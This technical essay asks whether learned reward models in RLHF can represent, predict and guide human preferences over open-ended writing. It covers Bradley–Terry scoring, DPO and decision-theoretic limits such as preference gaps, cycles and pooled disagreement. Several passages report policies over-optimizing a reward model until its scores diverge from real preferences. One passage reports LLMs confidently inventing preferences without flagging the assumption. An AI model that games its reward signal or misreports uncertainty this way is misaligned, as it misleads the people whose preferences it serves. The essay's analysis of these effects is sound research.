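# Whether learned reward models can capture human preferences over open-ended outputs

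## Reward models and what it means to capture a preference

A reward model is a learned function that scores responses to a prompt, and the score is meant to track which responses people prefer. AI developers use reward models for tasks such as writing short stories, where they cannot define a good output precisely enough for a program to check it. They collect people's judgments, fit the reward model to them, and train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

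Suppose a hundred readers compare two endings to a story about a man who drives four hundred kilometres to return a ladder to a friend he has not spoken to since a quarrel. In ending A, he leans the ladder against the friend's wall and drives home. In ending B, the friend opens the door and they carry it into the shed together. Of the hundred readers, 73 choose A. A reward model that fits these choices gives A the higher score. It also scores endings that nobody has compared, for stories that none of these readers has seen. Developers build reward models for this purpose because a system in training may write millions of responses, far more than people can read.

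The ladder story is invented, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They gave a language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) short excerpts from books, and it wrote continuations of 24 tokens each. People picked the best of four, judging positive sentiment in one task and vivid physical description in another. After the model trained on scores derived from about 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for description. They were judging style, though, not which continuation made the better story.

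### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual procedure, as used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The procedure starts with prompts, which for InstructGPT came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Of the customer prompts in the reward-model data, 45.6 percent were requests to generate text; one illustrative prompt asks for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. A language model then writes several responses to each prompt, between four and nine for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, called "labelers", ranked these responses. Each ranking is split into pairwise comparisons, judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

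Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for grades in early experiments, but found that people had trouble making fine numerical distinctions consistently.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Give every response a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Then write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative:

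$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent. A difference of one point gives $1/(1+0.368)=0.731$, so people should prefer the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time. Two points give 88 percent, and three give 95 percent. In the ladder story, then, ending A leads by one point. The two scores could be 1 and 0, or 6 and 5.

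The function itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of the layer that produces probabilities for the next token, developers attach one that produces a single number. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen ending one point above the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the chosen ending one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model's parameters is larger. When 73 readers prefer A and 27 prefer the other ending, the average loss is lowest when A scores $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99, points higher. A perfect fit therefore reproduces the split among the readers rather than increasing A's lead without limit.

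InstructGPT's reward model had to fit comparisons on about 33,000 prompts with one set of parameters, which it could do only by learning features that many responses share. These features let it score new text, but they also cause many of its mistakes.

### What a score means

Adding 5 to the score of every possible ending of the ladder story changes none of the predicted preferences, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry fraction by $e^5$, which cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and, under the usual training objective, the same best policy (the language model that writes the responses and trains on the scores).

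A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If the ladder ending gets a 4 and a limerick written for another prompt gets a 2, the scores don't show which is better written, because no labeler ever compared responses to different prompts. Developers choose the zero point by convention. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Stretching the scale, unlike moving the zero point, changes the predictions. Doubling every score turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2, which raises the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response from 73 percent to 88 percent.

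The difference between two outputs' rewards also doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give a numerical example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An evaluator always values one type of output at 1, and values another type at 10 in 40 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest. The first type wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although the second has an average value of 4. Similarly, in fiction, a competent ending that means little to anyone could win most comparisons with a strange one that some readers love.

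### Classifiers, generative reward models and judges

The design described so far is a sequence-classifier reward model, which outputs a number directly, with no written reasoning. Lambert treats it as the default. A generative reward model is instead trained to give its verdict as text, for instance by naming the better response, with or without an argument first. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that does the same work from a prompt alone, without special training. Lambert puts the last two under one heading, and they are hard to tell apart by their output. He reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which tells the model to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, to disregard the order and length of the responses, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

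For stories and poems, a classifier and a judge differ mostly in where their standard comes from. A classifier gets its standard from the comparisons its developers collected, in addition to what the underlying language model already represents about text. A judge's standard comes from general training and the wording of the prompt, so it can rank two endings even if it was never given a dataset of readers' choices between endings. A judge that only compares pairs may not have a score at all, because it can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no three numbers fit that pattern.

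### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that the quantity to maximize, on average, is

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

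Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the probability of the response under the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the original model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible policy for this objective multiplies the original model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

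In the ladder story, the best policy depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and A leads by one point. With $\beta=1$, the best policy favours A over B by 73 to 27, the same split as among the readers. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, so the roughly one quarter of readers who wanted the shed will almost never get it. The reward model's score correctly reflects the split among readers, but the optimization turns the majority's choice into a near-certainty.

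Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the need for a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy so that the score becomes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy, which then serves as an implicit reward model. Because DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, any flaws in that assumption as an account of taste remain.

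The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) uses this method to improve a model's responses. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would change the Bradley–Terry probabilities but not which response is selected.

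### Open-ended outputs

An open-ended output is a response to a request that has many good answers and no test of correctness. Lambert contrasts asking which poem about a goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. Where right answers exist, developers can check responses against them or train an outcome reward model, which predicts whether an answer is correct. The known answers also give developers an independent way to detect when a reward model has gone wrong. People's judgments of the goldfish poems can be checked only against other judgments, and people often disagree. Even though Ziegler and colleagues shared an understanding of their sentiment and summary tasks, they picked the same best response out of four only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

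Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort short English queries that people had sent to a chatbot. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that they allow more than one valid response, and 8,817 as closed. This standard is looser than requiring that no test of correctness exist, since the open-ended group includes explanations of concepts, which can be plainly false. The three-to-one ratio is therefore best read as comparing requests that leave room for choice with those that don't.

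Many outputs are open-ended in some respects and not in others:

- A factual essay with a style. The date of a battle is right or wrong whatever readers prefer. The order of the argument, the tone and the decision to open with the battle have no key.
- A joke. Laughter looks like a test, but it is a fact about an audience on an occasion, and the same joke can fail in the next room. It is better to count laughter as one more human judgment, made quickly.
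- A poem in a set form. A program can count fourteen lines and, less reliably, check the rhymes. A sonnet that passes may still be dull, and a good poet may drop a line on purpose.

InstructGPT's labelers made much the same division, recording whether each output met the constraints in the instruction, yes or no, and separately rating its overall quality from 1 to 7. The difficulty for reward models lies in the aspects of overall quality that such checks can't settle.

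### Representation, prediction and guidance

The claim that a reward model "captures" human preferences can mean any of three things. Representation means that some assignment of numerical scores to responses matches what people prefer. Prediction means that the learned score agrees with people's choices, including choices between responses that were not in the training data. Guidance means that training a model on the score, or using it to select among outputs, yields outputs that people prefer.

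Whether a score can represent people's preferences depends on the preferences themselves, however the reward model is trained. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one response to another more than half the time, the preferred response must have the higher score. No set of scores can satisfy this rule if people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whether real preferences are consistent enough for a score to represent them is a question for decision theory and psychology.

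Even when a reward function can represent a reader's preferences exactly, a learned reward model may fail to predict them. Suppose a reader always prefers the ending that leaves more unsaid, and in every pair she judged, that ending was also the shorter one. A reward model that has learned to favor short endings fits her choices as well as one that has learned to favor reticent endings, but it will misjudge an ending that is both long and reticent. Many functions fit the same comparisons, so a reward model can generalize badly even from labels that contain no mistakes. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of the method.

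In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a reward model undervalued improvements that made summaries shorter. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often people and two reward models preferred the improved versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time.

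That same reward model did well on ordinary pairs. It agreed with labelers on 66.5 percent of comparisons between news summaries, nearly matching the 66.9 percent rate at which labelers agreed with one another. But a reward model that predicts preferences this well can still be a poor guide for training. The researchers trained a range of policies on the scores of an earlier version of the reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but under heavy training the scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. The same could happen with a policy trained to write stories. If endings with a striking last image usually win comparisons, the score may keep rising as the policy adds more and more images, producing endings unlike any that the readers compared.

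A reward model can predict preferences without representing them exactly, and it can be a useful guide without predicting them well. Suppose a reader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match all three preferences, but scores of 3, 2 and 1 match two of them. Similarly, if 60 percent of the time a reward model picks the ending that readers prefer, a writer who uses it to choose between two drafts still does better than by tossing a coin. An argument that preferences cannot be represented exactly therefore doesn't settle how useful an approximate score would be.

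Whether a reward model guides a policy well also depends on whose preferences count as the standard. Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a policy with the same pool of labelers who trained it shows only that it fits those labelers, not that their judgments "capture what we really care about". The InstructGPT team acknowledged a related problem, that its labelers had not written the prompts and had to infer from the text alone what the person asking for a story had wanted.

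### What stays fixed

A reward model's parameters do not change after training, so it always gives the same score to the same prompt and response. It can still favour brevity in a limerick and length in a saga, because the score depends on the prompt. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that have a stable value for a given situation and action, whereas human preferences change with experience. Someone who admired the man driving home from his friend's wall may be tired of such endings by the tenth story, but the reward model will give that story the same score as if it had come first.

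Outputs also change, and faster. As the policy trains, its text becomes less like the samples that people compared, so the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but the result is still a fixed function. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run and compared the results with those from a reward model trained once, on the original model's outputs. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with the updated reward model 71 percent of the time. For continuations of book excerpts, the updates made no clear difference, possibly because those tasks required only 24 tokens and one named quality of style.

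## Whether one reader's preferences form a score

The easiest case for a score is a single reader judging responses to one prompt, on one occasion and for one purpose. Disagreement between people and facts missing from the prompt only make a score harder to define. Even in the easiest case a score may not exist, and decision theory gives the exact conditions under which it does.

A reader's preferences over a finite set of texts are complete if, for any two texts, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. A score can reproduce her preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, counts this among the results that economics students prove in their first year.

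The proof gives each text a score equal to the number of texts in the set that it is at least as good as. If the reader strictly prefers A to B, then by transitivity A's count includes every text in B's count. It also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A scores higher. If she finds the two equally good, their counts are the same. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order has no cycles, so no score can reproduce preferences that have a gap or a cycle.

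The restriction to finite sets matters in theory. A reader might rank responses by feeling and use clarity only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if both qualities vary continuously, no standard utility function can represent it, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* attribute to Debreu. This hardly matters for text, because a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many responses.

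A score can therefore fail this reader only if she has no view about some pairs of texts, if her preferences are circular (she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), or if her choice between two texts depends on which other texts are on offer. In each case, there is no single ranking for the score to represent.

### Gaps

Suppose the reader asked for a poem about a dead goldfish and received an elegy and a comic ballad, and she thinks neither is better. An editor then improves one weak line in the elegy. The revised elegy is clearly better than the original, but she still doesn't think it is better than the ballad. This means the original elegy and the ballad were not equally good, even though neither was better. If they had been equally good, anything better than the elegy would also have been better than the ballad.

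Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces one version to Joseph Raz, who compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and another to Derek Parfit, who imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Those versions concern value, but R. Duncan Luce had already published one about preferences in 1958.

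No assignment of a single number to each poem fits the reader's judgments. If the ballad gets a 5, the original elegy must also get a 5. The mended elegy must then get more than 5, which ranks it above the ballad, contrary to the reader's judgment. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz concludes more generally that incommensurable items can't be measured even on a purely ordinal scale.

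One response is that the elegy and the ballad are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for this fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Each step back up the line is a small improvement in one respect, and Chang finds it implausible that such a step could make a comparable pair incomparable. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, though neither is more creative and they are not equals. The same reasoning applies to a line of elegies that improves in small steps from a dreadful one to the elegy about the goldfish.

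Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, offers a different explanation, that words such as "better" are vague. In a continuous line of elegies, those at the top are better than the ballad and those at the bottom are worse. In the middle, either it is false that the elegies are better and false that they are worse, as the small-improvement argument suggests, or these claims are neither true nor false, which is vagueness. Broome argues that the two can't be combined. By his "collapsing principle", if it is false that the ballad is better than some elegy, but not false that the elegy is better than the ballad, then the elegy is better. A judge who had to award a prize to one of them wouldn't hesitate. But then a middle zone where both claims are false would need perfectly sharp boundaries. If its upper boundary were vague, it would be false that the ballad is better than an elegy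 on that boundary, but not false that the elegy is better than the ballad, so by the principle the elegy would simply be better.

Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these weaken Broome's argument. But Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without the principle. Another argument for the view is that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so there is less need for a fourth relation.

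The dispute matters less for a reward model than it does in philosophy. If "better" is vague, several precise rankings fit what the reader means equally well, and giving each poem a single score means choosing one of them arbitrarily. If the poems are on a par, any such scores misdescribe them. Single scores would be right only if the reader had a definite preference that she hadn't yet discovered, and Chang rejects that account of these cases.

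However, Dean shows that preferences with gaps but no cycles still have a one-way score, in which any text the reader prefers to another scores higher. A higher score doesn't always mean that she prefers the text, because she may have no view. Training on such a score would not favour a text over one that she likes better, but it could favour the mended elegy over the ballad even though she has no view on which is better.

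Comparison data can fail to distinguish a labeler who has no view on which of two poems is better from one who judges them equally good. If they have to pick one, both labelers pick arbitrarily, and over many trials their choices split the same way.

Language models may fill gaps in a person's stated preferences more systematically. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of single items and asked questions that sometimes couldn't be answered from the ranking. Some questions asked which of two bundles the person would prefer when neither bundle matched the other item for item. On almost every such pair, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held twenty. They seldom mentioned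 that this was an assumption.

The models did not always invent an answer, though. When given a partial list of comparisons and asked whether someone preferred one item to another, GPT-5.2 and an open-weight model, OSS-120B, tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences linked them. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize gaps but led Claude to choose it even when the comparisons determined the answer. These questions involved stated rankings rather than poems, so the results don't show how an LLM judge treats the elegy and the ballad. They are still a reason not to take a judge's confident verdict as evidence that a preference exists.

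### Cycles

A reader's preferences can form a cycle even when the reader weighs several qualities in a way that seems sensible. Suppose the reader rates three poems from 1 to 3 on originality, clarity and feeling, and prefers, of any two poems, the one rated higher on more of these qualities.

| | Originality | Clarity | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Poem B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Poem C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

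Suppose a reader rates three poems on originality, clarity and feeling, in that order. She gives A 3, 1 and 2; B 2, 3 and 1; and C 1, 2 and 3. If she prefers whichever poem wins on more criteria, she prefers A to B for its originality and feeling, B to C for its originality and clarity, and C to A for its clarity and feeling, so no score fits her preferences. The cycle comes from counting wins, which ignores their size. If she added up the ratings instead, all three poems would tie at 6. If she gave originality half the weight, clarity 30 percent and feeling 20 percent, A would come first with 2.2, ahead of B with 2.1 and C with 1.7. Taste can therefore have several dimensions and still fit a score.

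The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Across his five gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked nearly alike, and he expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was easy to see, so there he expected people to take the better chance. He tested the eight people whose choices had been the most intransitive in a pre-test. Each chose between every pair 20 times, and some, but not all, showed the predicted cycle.

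A similar cycle could occur in revision. A poet adds one striking image per draft, and each image makes the poem slightly harder to follow. A reader who compares each draft with the previous one might always prefer the newer draft, because she notices the new image but not the small loss of clarity. But she might prefer the first draft to the tenth if she compared those two directly.

Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested sets of lotteries structured much like the three poems, in which each lottery beats the next on most of its possible outcomes and the last beats the first. For some sets, a cycle was the most common pattern of choice, even after the researchers considered explanations based on random but transitive choice. Counting wins doesn't explain the result, though, because more of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one it would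 predict.

The evidence that human preferences form cycles is weaker than *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests. The paper asserts that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons, but Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) reviewed earlier tests and found no consensus that any situation produces them systematically. Those tests also used gambles, which have few attributes, all easy to see. A reader has to judge a poem's clarity before she can weigh it, which gives her more room for error and perhaps also for settling on an overall impression.

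Decision theorists have a standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, which appears as an exercise in lecture notes from Simon Fraser University. Someone with such preferences who will pay a dollar to exchange each option for one she prefers will end up with the option she started with and less money, ready to make the same trades again. This is a reason to avoid cycles when trading, but it has less force for someone who reads three poems and enjoys each more than the last.

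### Choices that shift with the options

A score gives each text a number that doesn't depend on which other texts are available. So if a reader who chooses by score picks a text from a large set, she must also be willing to pick it from any subset of it that includes that text. Dean lists this rule among the conditions for rational choice.

Two well-known effects in consumer research break this rule. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose one of two options when a third is added that resembles it but is clearly worse, as long as the third is not also clearly worse than the other option. Suppose a reader is torn between an original but obscure poem and a clear but conventional one, and leans slightly towards the original. If she is then shown a third poem that is also conventional but less clear than the second, she won't choose it, but it makes the second poem look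 better, and she may switch to that one.

In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme. If the reader is also offered a poem that is clearer than the clear one but made entirely of stock phrases, the clear poem becomes the middle option, neither the most obscure nor the most trite. That may be enough for her to choose it.

The best-known demonstrations of these effects involve products described by a couple of attributes, such as price and quality, and the effects may be weaker for texts that readers experience as a whole. Butler and Pogrebna also found that choices changed systematically when they enlarged or reduced a set of lotteries, so the problem also occurs outside shopping. It could affect reward-model data when labelers rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's did. If a weak response in the list raised the rank of a similar one, pairs taken from that ranking could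 be distorted without including the response that caused it.

A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the extra poem gave the reader information. After seeing a clumsy attempt at plain writing, she may realize how hard the clear poem was to write and think more of it, while still judging by the same standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, theorists have used this reply to protect the rules of rational choice, but it is doubtful that anyone can tell when the reply applies without already assuming those rules.

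### Repeating a judgment

Many apparent cycles and reversals might be mistakes. To find out, researchers need to know how often one person gives the same verdict when she compares the same outputs again. Agreement between labelers doesn't show this, because it reflects both differences between people and each person's inconsistency.

Experienced judges of writing can change their own verdicts nearly half the time. In *An Examination of Examinations* (1935), Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes had 14 examiners mark the same 15 school history scripts twice, at least a year apart. In 92 of the 210 cases, the examiner changed his verdict between fail, pass and credit. This probably overstates how inconsistent a reader would be when comparing two poems side by side, since a one-point change in mark can move a borderline script into another class.

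Much smaller random errors are enough to produce cycles. Suppose a reader truly ranks A above B above C, but gets any comparison wrong one time in five. If she judges each pair twice, her two verdicts agree 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). Across the three comparisons, she produces a cycle 16 percent of the time, although her real preferences have none. Repeating the comparisons can distinguish random error from cyclic preferences. If her preferences really were cyclic, the same cycle would tend to return, whereas this reader would give the same cycle in two independent sessions less than 2 percent of the time. Birnbaum and Schmidt describe deciding between "true violations" and "random errors" as the problem that frustrated earlier research, and they address it with an explicit model of error.

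Some inconsistency comes from changes in what the reader wants, rather than from error or cyclic preferences. On Monday she wants originality and ranks the poems A, B, C. On Tuesday she wants clarity and ranks them B, C, A, and on Wednesday she wants feeling and ranks them C, A, B. Each day's ranking is transitive, but over the three days she prefers A to B twice, B to C twice, and C to A twice. Such changes could also explain Tversky's data, since a cycle in someone's most frequent choices doesn't prove that the person ever held cyclic preferences.

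This defends the reader's rationality, but the preferences still don't form a single score. A fixed function trained on all three days has to match those frequencies, and no ranking of the poems does. Treating the inconsistency as noise works for errors that cancel out over repeated judgments, but not for changes of mood or purpose, because the average then describes preferences the reader never held at any one time.

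### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

The representation result concerns only order. The Bradley–Terry model also has to reproduce how often the reader chooses each text, which is a much stronger demand. Because the odds of choosing A over B are the ratio of their strengths, the odds must multiply:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_C}=\frac{p_A}{p_B}\times\frac{p_B}{p_C}$$

Under the model, a reader who prefers A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1 must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that this structure is exactly what the model requires. Each text must have one positive number, and the odds for every pair must equal the ratio of the two texts' numbers.

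A reader can have a consistent ranking and still break this rule. Suppose she chooses A over B 67 percent of the time, B over C 75 percent, and A over C also 75 percent. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but her odds of choosing A over C are 3 to 1, not the 6 to 1 that the rule requires. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities are about 62, 70 and 80 percent, all of them wrong. If the developers never collect comparisons of A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and predicts 86 percent for A over C. The learned score therefore depends on which pairs the developers collect, even when the reader and the poems stay the same.

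The elegy and the ballad show where such failures are likely. The mended elegy is easy to compare with the original because they differ in only one line and the change is an obvious improvement. Suppose the reader prefers the mended version to the original 95 percent of the time. She chooses the mended version over the ballad 52 percent of the time, and the original over the ballad 48 percent of the time. These choices fit a ranking with the mended version first, the ballad second and the original third. But given her choices against the ballad, the Bradley–Terry model implies that she should prefer the mended version to the original only 54 percent of the time. The model cannot represent two texts that are close in overall appeal but easy to choose between.

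Finite scores also cannot match a reader who always chooses A over B, because the odds are infinite. For the three poems in the cycle, if each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons and all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

A good fit can also come from how developers built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the winning and losing responses are drawn independently for each prompt. Developers can arrange this by taking winners from one source and losers from another, such as published poems and a weak language model's drafts. The score then equals the logarithm of how many times likelier the good source is to produce a text than the bad one. This score may separate the two sources well but still reveal little about how a reader ranks one published poem against another.

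### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning rests on the broader claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal received over time. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed this claim, known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions someone's preferences must meet for it to be true.

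Their conditions apply to lotteries as well as to single outcomes. This suits language models, since a policy can write a different response each time, and a choice between two policies is a choice between lotteries over texts. The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for rational choice under risk:

- Completeness and transitivity apply as before, but now to lotteries over texts.
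- Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity requires that, if the reader prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C be exactly as good to her as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function whose average value ranks every lottery. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the relative sizes of differences in utility are now meaningful. If the reader is indifferent between ending B and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C, then B's utility is 70 percent of the way from C's to A's. Her choices between lotteries show how strongly she prefers one ending to another, which her choices between single endings do not.

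A reader's preferences over fiction may violate independence. Suppose the reader likes two endings equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either one for certain, because she would rather not know in advance which she will get. Expected utility can't represent this preference, because it averages the two equal utilities and so gives the toss the same value as either ending. A score attached to single outputs therefore can't express a taste for variety among them.

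Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, for rewards that depend only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. When the factor is 1, a person facing an even chance of two histories must not care which of them the step is added to. Stories easily break this rule. Suppose an opening sentence about the friends' quarrel could be added to either of two versions of the ladder story, one that doesn't otherwise mention the quarrel and one that explains it fully in the next paragraph. A reader would care a great deal which version got the sentence, because only the first needs it. This counts against scoring a story sentence by sentence and adding up the results, but not against scoring the finished story, as the reward models described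 earlier do, because Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the completeness axiom. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale, and conclude that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparable values. They don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to recognize what the axioms exclude and consider other ways of describing goals. The paper on the reward hypothesis, which Abel co-wrote, distinguishes indifference from having no preference.

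The elegy and the ballad are a stronger case against reward models than the beach and the breakfast, because reward models compare responses to the same prompt. Abel and colleagues quote Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length, and a prompt often specifies the respect in which to compare responses. The elegy and the ballad answer the same request for the same reader, yet the gap in that reader's preferences remains.

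### Models without a single score

When preferences form cycles, developers can use a model that predicts comparisons instead of scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer one to the other. It makes no Bradley–Terry assumption, so its estimates can form a cycle. Because there is no score to maximize, training becomes a game, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as two policies each proposing a response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses no other policy's responses beat on average. If each of the three cyclic poems has a two-thirds chance of beating the next, the equilibrium is to write each a third of the time. Any poem then wins half its comparisons against the mixture.

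A pairwise model doesn't give each poem its own score, so a developer who wants to sort 100 poems needs 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. If the comparisons contain a cycle, there may still be no best poem. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which computes a score for each pair that changes sign when the two responses swap places. It can represent cycles, but like other pairwise models, it gives each poem a 50% chance of being preferred both when the two are equally good and when the reader can't compare them.

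Where a reader's preferences have gaps, the natural alternative to a single score is a range or set of scores. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, examines Joshua Gert's proposal to give each item an interval of numbers and to count one item as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This rule can miss small improvements. If the original elegy gets the interval 3 to 5 and the mended one gets 3.1 to 5.1, the intervals overlap, so the mended elegy doesn't count as better, although it plainly is.

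A set of utility functions avoids this. One function might reflect a taste for wit and another a taste for feeling, and the reader prefers a text only when every function ranks it higher. The mended elegy beats the original on both functions. It beats the ballad on feeling but loses on wit, so the reader has no preference between them. Decision theorists have studied such preferences for decades, and Bowling and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's 1962 axioms, which leave out completeness. A set of functions can't represent cycles, because if A beats B on every function and B beats C on every function, A also beats C on every function. It also leaves many choices open. A policy that made a change only when every function ranked the new version higher could mend limp lines indefinitely, but it could never choose between writing the elegy and writing the ballad.

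## One score for readers who disagree

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons pooled from dozens of labelers or thousands of users, and the model generally gets no information about who made each choice. Even if a score could represent each reader's preferences perfectly, readers may want different things, and the model still has to give each response a single score. The Bradley–Terry loss resolves these conflicts by a specific rule, which developers seldom choose deliberately.

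Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that rule is. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a labeler's choice without being an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often a response wins on average against the responses in the pool:

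$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the pool of responses to a prompt, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which readers choose $a$ over $b$. A response counts as winning half the time against itself. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower.

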